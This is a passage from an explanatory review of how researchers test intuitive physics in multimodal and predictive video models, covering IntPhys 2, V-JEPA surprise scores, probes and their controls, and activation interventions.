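GPT-5.4 is the only closed model here, so the table can't support a claim about closed models in general. It scores 95.0% without the video, which shows that the questions can be answered from their text alone, as *Mirage* found for other benchmarks. The open models do nearly as well without the video. When the text and the video disagree, GPT-5.4 loses less than 5 points and the open models lose between 28 and 46. If anything, this suggests that only GPT-5.4 was checking the text against the video.

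Even that is uncertain, because the study reports no test of models on the contradictory text without the video. A strong model might spot some of the false statements just because they sound wrong. The study lists its incomplete no-video results as a limitation, and it has no such results for frame selection or ordering, the tasks designed to require the video.

### When trusting the expectation is rational

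All four designs treat an answer that follows expectation as a failure. That isn't always fair. Suppose that 1% of the balls in a model's experience float, and that the model perceives correctly 90% of the time, whether the ball floats or falls. It now perceives a floating ball. Bayes' rule, which combines a prior expectation with new evidence, gives the chance that the ball really floated:

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.009 ÷ 0.108 ≈ 8%

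If 10 of every 1,000 balls float in the ordinary world and a model misperceives 10% of all balls, it would correctly perceive 9 floating balls and mistake 99 falling ones for floating. Even when the model perceives a ball as floating, the best single answer is therefore "it fell". Always answering from perception would make the model wrong 10% of the time, compared with 1% if it always answered "it fell".

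The same reasoning applies to a false quantity. A person who reads that a car is 5,670 metres long will suspect a typing error. Rational inference can also produce the partial slopes. If someone averages a measurement with an expectation on a logarithmic scale and gives the measurement a weight of 0.7, the slope is exactly 0.7.

However, this defence depends on how many frames the model sees and how accurately it perceives them. If it perceives the ball floating in three frames instead of one, and its errors in each are independent, the chance that the ball floated rises from 8% to 88%. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, since a model that misreads one frame is likely to misread the next. If perception were right 99% of the time, a single frame would bring the chance to 50%.

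The 1% may also be the wrong starting point. CAIT asks which caption better describes a picture, and pictures of rabbits chasing tigers are much more common than real rabbits chasing tigers. In *InPhyRe*, the three clips should change what the model expects next, as a single clip did for people.

Some errors don't fit the defence. No expectation about the world can justify giving different answers for 10 mm and 1 cm, or reaching the right conclusion about the bicycle and then reporting the other one, as InternVL-3.5 did.

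### Weak eyesight or ignored evidence

To tell weak eyesight from ignored evidence, researchers need to measure what the model perceives separately from what it concludes.

For CAIT, Ling and colleagues had each model describe the picture without seeing the captions. Three strong models then read only the description and chose a caption. When they read the original instructions for the pictures instead, they chose correctly about 98% of the time, so a good description is enough to identify the right caption.

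| Model | Answers directly | Others answer from its description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 38.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 32.8% | 70.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.8% | 54.1% |

Qwen3-VL 4B and Gemma 3 4B have the same direct score, but apparently for different reasons. Qwen's descriptions usually included the reversed roles, but its answers contradicted them. Gemma's descriptions got the roles right little more often than chance.

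The comparison is imperfect because writing a description gives the model more room to work than answering with a single letter does, and analysis before the answer also helped Qwen. Gemma may have described the scenes poorly because it couldn't make out who was chasing whom, or because its expectations led it to describe an ordinary scene as it wrote.

A cleaner control would ask questions about the same picture that don't suggest an expected answer, such as which animal is on the left and which way each one faces. For the floating ball, the question would be how high the ball is above the floor in each frame. The answers would show how often the model perceives the scene correctly, which is the rate Bayes' rule needs. Suppose the prior probability that the ball floats is 1%. If a model placed the ball correctly 90% of the time, "it fell" would be a sensible answer to a single frame. If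 it did so 99.9% of the time, the chance that the ball floated would be 91%, and the prior would no longer justify that answer.

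## What do tests without words show?

Predictive video models don't produce text, so they can't answer questions such as whether a ball will fall. Researchers test them with a method that psychologists developed for infants.

### Longer looks at impossible events

In a violation-of-expectation test, psychologists show an infant two similar events, one possible and one impossible, and measure how long the infant looks at each. A longer look at the impossible event suggests that the infant expected something else.

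In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. The researchers then placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box, and in the impossible event it swung all the way, as if the box were gone. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though it repeated the movement they had grown bored with.

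Looking time is an indirect measure, and infants might just like watching a screen that moves further. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) cites a 2024 overview by Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon for the point that interpreting looking time depends on the controls and on what the experimenter measures. It also cites studies in which where infants looked, or when their pupils widened, revealed reactions that total looking time hid. Both problems also arise with models, whose results can reflect a preference unrelated to physics and whose totals can hide details.

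### Prediction error as surprise

For a model, researchers replace looking time with prediction error. The best-known example uses V-JEPA, a predictive video model from Meta. V-JEPA doesn't predict pixels. Its encoder turns each small patch of video into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the model learns to predict the representations of parts that its trainers have hidden. The test works on a short window of video, often 16 frames:

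1. The encoder, f, computes representations of the first few frames, called the context.
2. A second network, the predictor p, uses them to predict the representations of the frames that follow.
3. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, g, computes the actual representations of those later frames.
4. The surprise for the window is the distance between the two:

S = ‖p(f(context frames)) − g(later frames)‖₁

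The bars with the small 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the prediction were (0.2, 0.5) and the actual values (0.3, 0.1), the distance would be 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The calculation repeats as the window moves forward, and the clip's score is the average distance over all windows. In a matched pair, the clip with the higher score counts as the one the model identified as impossible.

The differences in surprise between possible and impossible clips are small. In one set of clips about hidden objects, the average surprise was about 0.570 for impossible clips and 0.560 for possible ones, and scores within each group typically varied by more than that gap. A cluttered scene in which nothing odd happens can therefore score higher than a simple one in which a ball vanishes. Comparing two nearly identical clips removes most of this variation. For judging a single clip, the highest surprise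 in any window works better than the average.

Pairs alone don't rule out a bias toward one kind of ending. A model whose prediction error is always higher when a ball changes direction will pass every pair in which the change of direction is the impossible event. IntPhys, a benchmark of simulated videos, and its successor *IntPhys 2* use four videos of each scene to address this. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick obstacle in the way.

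| | Ball changes direction | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the path | Possible | Impossible |
| Clear path | Impossible | Possible |

Each ending is possible in one scene and impossible in the other. A model that reacts only to the ending gets one pair right and the other wrong, so it averages 50%.

### The 98% result

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied this test to V-JEPA, which had been trained on ordinary internet video and none of the test material. It picked the impossible clip in 98% of the IntPhys pairs, 66% of the GRASP pairs and 62% of the pairs in InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. A version trained on 128 hours of distinct video still got more than 70% of the IntPhys pairs right for every property.

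The IntPhys result, 177 correct pairs out of 180, is hard to explain away. The four-video design rules out a simple preference for certain endings. The researchers chose the context length that gave the best score for each property, but no context length could raise a guessing model's score to 98%. They conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics by predicting video in a learned representation, without the built-in knowledge of objects that some psychologists attribute to infants.

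The other two benchmarks support a narrower claim. Some GRASP videos contain accidental cues, and untrained networks scored between 54% and 58% on five of the properties it tests. V-JEPA did much better on support (98.1%) and gravity (74.9%), but not reliably better on solidity, collision or colour constancy. Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that V-JEPA is close to chance on interactions between objects. A ball meeting a raised lip at the edge of a table is one such interaction.

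Success on one benchmark is also weak evidence of success on another. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) reports that a mid-sized version of V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, scored 96.9% on IntPhys and 53.0% on GRASP. It reports similar results for a related training method in which a fixed network supplies the targets, so the gap doesn't depend on the details of V-JEPA. *Time-JEPA* (2026) added physical measurements recorded over time to the training and reached 57.8% on GRASP pairs, 2.2 points more than a matched model trained on video alone.

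Garrido and colleagues also reported that VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, barely beat untrained networks, as did the multimodal models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The multimodal models took a different test, in which a written prompt asked which of two videos broke the laws of physics, so the weaknesses of question-and-answer tests apply. Gemini replied that both videos were plausible in 10–15% of cases, which counted as errors. A model that did this 12% of the time and otherwise guessed would score 44%. Some multimodal models also strongly prefer one answer option. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026), two of them answered "A" in about 80% of their valid replies to two-option questions. For Qwen2-VL, Garrido and colleagues could also check the probability the model gave to each video, which was often close to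 50%. This gave little sign that the model knew more than its replies showed, though the probabilities still don't measure what it would predict from the video itself.

The contrast with pixel prediction has since weakened. The *IntPhys 2* study classes Cosmos-4B, an Nvidia model that generates video, as a pixel predictor because it works in a compressed format designed for reproducing pictures. Cosmos scored 85.4% on the original IntPhys test.

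### The drop to chance

*IntPhys 2* appeared four months after the V-JEPA result. It keeps the four-video design but hides an object in every scene, either behind something or by moving the camera away, and uses realistic lighting, shadows and backgrounds. Its main set has 1,012 videos, and its held-out set has 344 videos with unpublished answers.

| | Old IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
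|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | – | 52.3% | 49.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The scoring rules differ between rows. The study scored multimodal models on 1,012 single videos and predictive models on 506 pairs. The researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run for the main set, which helps a model that guesses. The best of twelve independent runs of pure guessing would average about 52.6% on the single videos and about 53.6% on the pairs. Qwen2.5-VL's 52.3% and V-JEPA's 53.8% are therefore about what guessing would produce. V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is higher than luck would normally give.

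The held-out scores are fairer because they come from a single run, but the held-out set is small. Guessing on its 172 pairs would score between about 42% and 58% in 19 tests out of 20, so V-JEPA 2's score on this set is consistent with guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 344 single answers, scored just above the range for guessing.

The study scored people by the majority vote of three annotators per video, which also raises the score. If the three made errors independently, one person would score about 89% where the majority scored 96.4%, and about 83% on the held-out set, where the majority scored 92.4%. Even one person would be far ahead of every model. People also had the harder task, because they judged single videos while the predictive models compared pairs.

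The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash (57.0% in the *Video-Index* audit) and the open models that Zhao and colleagues trained on twins score in the same low range.

It is less clear why V-JEPA fell from 98% to about 54%. It processes clips of three or four seconds, and the new videos last around ten. If a ball spends most of that time behind a screen, the frames that showed it may have dropped out of the context by the time it should reappear. The model then cannot detect that the ball is missing, even if it has learned object permanence. *IntPhys 2* names memory as a notable cause. Camera movement is a less likely cause, since V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 did slightly better when the camera moved than when it stayed still.

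Training on a child's view of the world didn't help. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A V-JEPA 2 model trained on more than 1.7 million hours scored 52%, and two other models trained on small collections scored 53% and 54%.

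The V-JEPA 2 figure is more than five points below the best run in the *IntPhys 2* study, which shows how much the settings matter. They also matter on the old test. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that surprise works better there when the predictor receives the output of the middle layers of V-JEPA 2's encoder instead of the final ones. Su and colleagues plotted surprise frame by frame and found nearly the same curves for a possible clip and its impossible twin. They conclude that a small amount of noise can decide which clip has the higher average surprise.

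### When stopping is more surprising than falling through a floor

A model can score 50% on a four-video test by guessing or by reacting consistently to the wrong feature of the videos. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found that a large version of V-JEPA 2 did the latter.

The researchers simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In one ending the ball stops at the height of the platform, and in the other it keeps falling. Only the first ending is physically possible with the platform, and only the second with the opening. The model received the first 12 of 48 frames, and the researchers measured its prediction error on the other 36, for 256 arrangements of the scene.

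The average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it fell, both over the opening and over the platform. Over the opening, this looks like an understanding of gravity, because a ball can't stop in mid-air. Over the platform, it is wrong, because a ball should land on a solid surface rather than pass through it.

Hristov and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, above which a clip counts as impossible. They set the threshold on separate scenes, then applied it to the new ones. It classified 80.7% of clips correctly over the opening but only 27.1% on the platform, where it flagged every lawful landing as impossible. Together with the overall false-alarm rate of about 69%, these figures imply the following shares.

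| Scene | What the ball does | Possible? | Clips flagged as impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Stops | Yes | 100% |
| Platform | Falls through | No | About 54% |
| Opening | Falls | Yes | About 38% |
| Opening | Stops in mid-air | No | Nearly all |

The threshold flagged almost every ball that stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. A model would behave this way if it extended the ball's motion but ignored the platform, like the route in the rolling-ball example that tracks the ball but ignores the lip. The 16-point difference between the two kinds of fall could mean that the model is weakly sensitive to solidity. But the scenes also differ in their shadows and in how much of the ball is hidden, so the model could be responding to appearance instead.

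Colour also affects the error. Hristov and colleagues shifted the colours of whole clips from Physion++, a benchmark about properties such as mass. This doesn't change the physics, but it lowered the error of a smaller V-JEPA 2 model. Replacing the moving clip with a single repeated frame raised the error, but that result is harder to interpret because a falling object that hangs still also violates physics.

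The same problem applies to smaller models that predict the effects of actions. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports consistently higher surprise when an object jumps to a random place than when nothing unusual happens. Hristov and colleagues confirmed that this model's error rises when they supply the wrong action, but it also rises when an object changes colour and stays where it is. Objects are expected to keep their colour, so some reaction to an abrupt change is reasonable. But the error also depended on which colour they chose. A block in one shade of blue produced a higher error than the same block in orange in 233 of 256 trials.

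Matched pairs protect against most of these effects, but a system that watches a single video and raises an alarm when the error passes a threshold has no such protection.

### Where in the video the surprise comes from

Averaging the error across patches can also hide an impossible event, even in a matched pair. A V-JEPA model typically divides each pair of frames into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Suppose a ball vanishes and the error rises by 0.07 in the four patches where it should have been. That adds only 4 × 0.07 ÷ 196 ≈ 0.0014 to the average. If the error in the other patches is 0.002 lower than in the possible clip, perhaps because of a shadow, the impossible clip gets the lower average error.

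Xu and Cai measured how often this matters. For each pair, they marked the violation as the patches where the two versions of the object differ, starting from the first frame with a difference. They then compared three scores: the usual one over the whole video, one over only the period of the violation, and one over only the marked patches in that period.

A model's prediction error over the whole frame can disagree with its error in the marked patches, where the impossible event happens. In one pair of clips, the error for the impossible clip was 0.069 higher than for the possible clip in the marked patches but 0.017 lower over the whole frame, so averaging hid a correct reaction. In another pair, the error for the impossible clip was 0.032 lower in the marked patches but 0.0007 higher over the whole frame. The usual method counts this second pair as a success, even though the extra error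 came from parts of the picture where nothing impossible happened.

They counted the pairs for one model on Physical Concepts, a set of simple simulated events.

| | Right in the marked patches | Wrong in the marked patches |
|---|---|---|
| Right over the whole frame | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole frame | 24 | 60 |

The usual method and the localised one disagree on 43 of 150 pairs, or 28.7%. However, this was a small model early in its training on video from baby-worn cameras, and it scored 44% by the usual method and 47% by the localised one. A model that can't do the task will have small, erratic differences in error, so its results flip easily. When training had finished, the two methods agreed on about 89% of pairs, but accuracy was still near 50%.

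In tests of continuity, the accuracy of a model trained on children's head-camera video fell from about 80% to 54% under localised scoring, so most of its apparent ability came from the wrong part of the video. The large V-JEPA model's accuracy rose from about 68% to 73% under the same scoring. In tests of whether objects keep their properties, the large V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 models both stayed relatively accurate under localised scoring, which supports the claim that they learned something about objects. In tests of whether an object keeps its direction, all four models scored below 50% under either scoring method.

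Localised scoring has its own bias. If a ball vanishes, the marked patches show a moving ball in the possible clip and an empty table in the impossible one, and an empty table is easier to predict. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had a higher error for the possible clip exactly where the violation was. Xu and Cai suggest that motion may be the cause but haven't tested this. A low localised score therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the physical expectation being tested, because moving objects may be harder to predict.

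### Video generators

Researchers have run related tests on models that generate video. These models learn to make video by removing noise, so *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they remove artificial noise from a clip. A generator should find this easier for a possible clip than for its impossible twin. The best of twelve generators got 43.6% of the comparisons wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong, although larger models tended to do better. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues) introduced Physics-IQ, which uses real footage. A generator continues a filmed event, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and software compares where, when and how much things move with what really happened. On a scale where a second recording of the same event scores 100, the best of eight generators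 scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora produced the most realistic-looking videos but scored lowest, at 10.0, partly because it often cut to a different view. Realism and physics scores had no significant correlation across the eight models, but with so few models only a very strong correlation would have been significant. These eight generators date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

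### Equal accuracy, different errors

A model can match people's accuracy but make mistakes on different videos than they do. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* using Physion, a benchmark of 1,200 short simulated scenes, such as toppling dominoes or falling objects. Each scene stops partway, and the viewer predicts whether two marked objects will touch. About 100 people judged each scene.

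Li and colleagues ran this test without using words or surprise. They kept V-JEPA 2 fixed and trained a small classifier on its representations, using about 8,000 other scenes with the answers supplied. They repeated the training eight times from different random starting points. The classifiers averaged 73.2%, and people averaged 74.2%.

The majority answer of the eight classifiers differed from the majority answer of the people on 26.4% of scenes. To see how much people differ from one another, the researchers split them at random into two halves, whose majority answers differed on only 4.8% of scenes. The researchers conclude that the model reaches its score by a different strategy from people's.

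The 4.8% figure understates how much people differ because it compares groups, not individuals. If 70% of people say that two objects will touch, two people chosen at random would disagree 42% of the time, but two groups of 50 would almost always both have a majority for "yes". A better baseline for one model would be how often one person disagrees with the majority of the others.

The model and people also tend to find some of the same scenes hard. Two systems that score 73.2% and 74.2% would disagree on about 39% of yes/no questions if their errors were independent, and on as few as 1% if they failed on the same scenes. The model and people disagreed on 26.4%, which is between the two.

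The results by type of scene are better evidence that V-JEPA 2 uses a different strategy from people. It beat people by 11.8 points on scenes with linked objects but trailed them by 10.5 on dominoes, where one event causes the next. It also trailed by 11.8 points on rolling and sliding, though Li and colleagues warn that some of those scenes are sensitive to how the software drew them. DINOv2, a model that processes each frame as a separate picture, reached 66.9% overall. A system can therefore come within about 7 points of people on average without representing motion, and scores on this benchmark depend heavily on how the scene is laid out.

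On scenes selected because most people got them wrong, people scored 30.7% and V-JEPA 2 scored 50.4%. Random guessing would also score 50%, so the gap isn't a sign that V-JEPA 2 understands physics better than people do.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model depends on visible cues, while people predict what will happen next. They report that disagreement was only 10.5% when the objects were already touching at the end of the visible part, compared with 26.8% when the answer required a prediction. But the objects were already touching in only about 38 scenes (3.2%), so the 10.5% represents about four disagreements.

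A different strategy can still be a form of understanding, since the working definition doesn't require human methods. People also misjudge a quarter of these scenes, so a model that agrees with them can be wrong. The result does show that equal scores are no evidence of the same reasoning. The result applies to V-JEPA 2 and the classifier together. Li and colleagues note that V-JEPA 2 may contain representations, unused by their classifiers, that are suited to simulating what happens next.

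## Do models hold physical information that their answers do not use?

Li and colleagues trained probes on V-JEPA 2's representations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to find out what information they contain. If a probe can distinguish possible clips from impossible ones but the model can't do so in its answers, the model may have competence that its answers don't show.

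### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether one layer of a model separates possible clips from impossible ones.

1. They run the model on clips with known labels and record that layer's activations. They usually average over all the patches, so that each clip gives one list of numbers, h.
2. They set some of the clips aside for testing.
3. On the other clips, they look for weights w and a constant b that make the score w·h + b positive for impossible clips and negative for possible ones. (To get w·h, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results.) The model itself doesn't change.
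4. They apply the same weights to the test clips and count the correct verdicts.

Suppose each clip gives only two numbers. The possible training clips are at (1, 3), (2, 4) and (1, 2), and the impossible ones are at (3, 1), (4, 3) and (3, 2). On a graph, the line where the two numbers are equal separates the groups, so the score can be the first number minus the second.

| New clip | Activations | Score | Verdict |
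|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | (2, 3) | −1 | Possible |
| Possible | (3, 2.5) | +0.5 | Impossible (wrong) |
| Impossible | (5, 3) | +2 | Impossible |
| Impossible | (2, 1) | +1 | Impossible |

The probe gets three of the four new clips right, or 75%. Testing on new clips matters because real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers per clip. With 1,000 numbers per clip and 500 training clips, a linear probe can almost always separate the training clips perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

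### From the vision encoder to the answer

*Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) compared the answers of nine open multimodal models with the information that probes could extract from inside them. The models were three sizes each of LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. The main test was GRASP, whose physics level has 16 simulated scenes, each with 128 physically possible and 128 physically impossible videos. In one scene, a dropped ball either falls to the floor or stops in mid-air.

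The models received ten frames of each video and had to judge, for example, whether a ball's path was plausible. The researchers tried letting the models answer freely, comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and having the models describe the video first. No model averaged more than 54% on GRASP, and the best reached about 52% on IntPhys 2. Some models could see the objects, since the largest Qwen model averaged 99.7% on GRASP's simpler questions about colour, shape, movement and direction when the researchers compared probabilities.

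They then trained probes on activations from three points in each model. For the language model, they used a short prompt and a detailed one that explained what counts as impossible, such as a ball that stops in mid-air.

| Point in the model | Result on GRASP |
|---|---|
| Vision encoder, last layer | Probes reach up to 85.0% |
| After the connector | Lower in most models, higher in two InternVL models |
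| Language model, last layer, detailed prompt | Above chance, but below the vision encoder in all nine models |
| The model's own answers | At most 54% |

So most connectors lose some of the information and the language model loses more, but some of it reaches the last layer and doesn't show up in the answers. Ballout and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in how the models combine vision with language, and that the vision encoder is not the cause.

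The gap between 85% and 54% exaggerates the loss, because the probe trained on about 3,300 labelled GRASP videos while the models received no examples. The text-only model that outscored radiologists on chest X-rays had the same kind of advantage. The researchers also probed only the language model's last layer. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* found that probe accuracy in video models peaks in the middle layers and falls towards the output, so the language model's middle layers may hold more physical information than its last.

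On IntPhys 2, every probe scored at chance, in the vision encoder as well as the language model. The problem on this benchmark therefore seems to start before the language model, but the evidence is thin. The test set was a tenth of the 1,012 videos, or about 101, and guessing on that many would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20.

Two other studies found information in models that didn't reach the output. Sreekumar and Boddeti trained linear probes on a small InternVL3 model. The probes identified which set of collision rules a clip followed with more than 90% accuracy, although open models did badly when they had to apply the altered rules. Clips that follow different rules may also look different, which would make them easier to tell apart. *CueClash* (2026) tested how two Qwen3-VL models represent depth. Probes recovered far more of a scene's layout from the smaller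 model's activations than appeared in the map it drew.

### Probes on video models

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of video model: V-JEPA, VideoMAE (which learns by filling in hidden pixels) and the video generator LTX-Video. The researchers trained three kinds of probe on each model: a linear probe, a small neural network and an attention probe. The attention probe receives every patch separately, so it can compare different moments in the clip, while the other two receive only an average.

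On IntPhys 2, a scene counted as correct only if both possible clips scored as more plausible than both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. For MVP, the researchers kept 4,943 pairs with questions about plausibility and gave the probes only the videos.

| | IntPhys 2: linear | Small network | Attention | MVP: linear | Small network | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
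| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 45.8% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 87.7% | 95.0% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 35.3% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 64.7% | 91.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 45.1% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 68.6% | 83.0% |
| Chance | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The ranking of the models depends on the probe. LTX-Video scores highest of the three with a linear probe and lowest with an attention probe. The IntPhys 2 scores come from 51 test scenes, so the nine-point gap between V-JEPA and VideoMAE is a difference of about five scenes. Punzo and colleagues conclude that no kind of training is best in every case.

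V-JEPA's surprise scores were close to chance on IntPhys 2, but here an attention probe finds a clear difference in the same kind of model. The model's prediction error therefore seems to miss information that its activations contain. This doesn't show that V-JEPA understands these scenes as well as or better than people, who scored 92.9% on MVP, because the probe was trained on 2,965 labelled MVP pairs with the same few types of question as the test pairs.

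In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) reached the seemingly different conclusion that video generators beat V-JEPA. They ran the generators' noise removal backwards, from a real clip to noise in 100 steps, and trained linear probes on the activations at the halfway point. Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, probes on the generator WAN classified 81.3% of single clips correctly, compared with 71.4% for probes on a V-JEPA 2 model.

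The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since Punzo and colleagues also found that a generator did well with linear probes. The size of the lead may depend on the averaging, because the 81% and 71% are means over all of a model's layers. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probes on V-JEPA 2 stayed near chance for the first third of the layers, then rose to about 85–95% on IntPhys. A model that scored 50% in the first third of its layers and 85% in the rest would average about 73%. On IntPhys 2 the lead disappeared, and all the models scored between about 55% and 68%.

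Linear probes on the generators also recovered quantities. On simulated videos of a thrown ball, they predicted the ball's starting position with an R² of at least 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit) and its starting velocity with an R² between 0.88 and 0.99. The researchers did not test whether a model also works out what follows from such quantities, for example where a rolling ball will stop.

### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

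A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up a skill that the model lacks. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They gave each distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always get label 17. Nothing in the language model could correspond to these labels, so a probe could learn them only by memorising words. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

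selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the second probe could memorise nearly all the random labels, its score on the real ones is much weaker evidence about the language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the inner workings of models, still presents selectivity as the answer to this problem. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make an unnatural task, because the best way to solve it is memorisation.

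Ballout and colleagues call their probes linear, but each had a hidden layer of 512 units, and they report no results with random labels. Punzo and colleagues did randomise the training labels for their attention probes, and accuracy on single clips fell to about 50%. This is good evidence that the set-up didn't leak the answers, but it is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's. In their test, words from the training text appear again in the test text, so a probe can score well by memorising each word's random label. Punzo and colleagues tested on new clips, so a probe trained on random labels would score about 50% however powerful it was. A test closer to Hewitt and Liang's would give a random label to each recurring feature, such as each combination of ball colour and background, and check whether the probe learned those labels.

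Another control uses an untrained network, which has the same structure as the model but random weights. If a probe does nearly as well on the untrained network's activations as on the model's, training contributed little to the result. Garrido and colleagues found that untrained networks beat chance on parts of GRASP, so some of its clips contain cues that a network can pick up without training.

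Esmati and colleagues also ran their probe on the compressed video that each generator takes as input. It scored 50%, so the generator's own layers must have made the difference between the clips easier to read. The researchers describe the physical signal as absent from the input, but that can't be literally true, because software can rebuild the whole video from the compressed version. No layer can contain more information about the clip than the input does. A linear probe measures how easily a simple formula can extract that information.

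### Visual shortcuts and new principles

Clips may also contain shortcuts that a probe can use. When Ballout and colleagues plotted the vision encoder's activations for one model, the videos grouped clearly by scene, not by whether they were possible. They report no test on scenes left out of the training data. A probe could therefore learn a separate rule for each of the 16 scenes, such as "in the dropping scene, a ball still in the air at the end means impossible", without learning a general rule about gravity.

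Punzo and colleagues checked for some shortcuts by altering the test videos. When they repeated a single frame for the whole clip, V-JEPA's pair accuracy on MVP fell from 95% to 11%, so the probe needed more than one frame. Guessing would give 25%, but accuracy can fall below that when both videos in a pair often get the same verdict. When they put the frames in random order, the probe still scored 72%. On IntPhys 2, the newest V-JEPA model scored 61% with or without shuffling, so its score didn't depend on the order of events.

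The strictest test of whether a probe generalizes is to leave a whole physical principle out of its training. For example, researchers could train the probe on clips about permanence and immutability, then test it on clips about solidity. A probe that detected a general signal of physical possibility would still work. Punzo and colleagues kept all the clips of a scene on the same side of the train-test split, but all four principles appeared on both sides.

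Some indirect evidence suggests a probe might not transfer well. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) trained a separate linear probe on a VideoMAE model for each of the three principles in IntPhys. A linear probe's weights define a direction, and probes that rely on the same information should have similar directions. The three directions were 76 to 86 degrees apart, where 90 degrees means no overlap. However, the probes were only 70–76% accurate, and noise alone can increase the angles between them. A probe on the model's first layer did almost as well as one on the best layer (69.8% and 70.1%), which suggests that simple visual features account for much of the score.

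*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a more careful design, though it tests language models on written physics problems, not video. The study trained a probe to predict which problems would lead a model to rely on a shortcut, then tested the probe on families of problems that were not in its training data. The probe scored 0.760 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. A simple classifier using only the problem's words scored 0.651, so more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing could be achieved without looking inside the model.

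### Changing the activations and watching the answer

Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that the information is in the model's activations. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

Three of the physics studies did intervene, but they measured the effect with a probe. Alam added a multiple of the probe's own direction to the model's activations, and the probability of "impossible" rose to 1. With the probe's score w·h + b, adding α times the unit vector w/‖w‖ gives

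w·(h + αw/‖w‖) + b = (w·h + b) + α‖w‖

A positive α always raises the score, whatever the direction represents in the model. Adding the direction after layer 5 had no effect because the probe was at layer 5, and later changes could not reach it. Alam instead takes the result as a sign that the physics is located in layer 5 and earlier.

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* reports a more informative intervention, which stopped part of V-JEPA 2 from comparing patches that were close together in time. Probe accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy at recognising objects in photographs fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. The information about physical plausibility therefore depends on these comparisons, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses that information when it makes predictions.

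Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer of a video generator at a time and used a probe to judge how plausible the resulting videos were. In WAN, noise reduced plausibility most around layers 3 to 5, but probes extracted the most information at layer 22. The layer where probes extract the most information can therefore be far from the layers that most affect plausibility.

Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, went further and watched the scores that models gave to their own answers. They used pictures instead of videos, with questions such as which side has more dots or what shape is partly hidden. Four multimodal models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families each processed two twin pictures with different correct answers. The researchers then:

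1. stopped at one layer while the model processed the first picture;
2. replaced the activations for that picture with those for its twin;
3. let the model continue, and checked whether its scores had moved towards the twin's answer.

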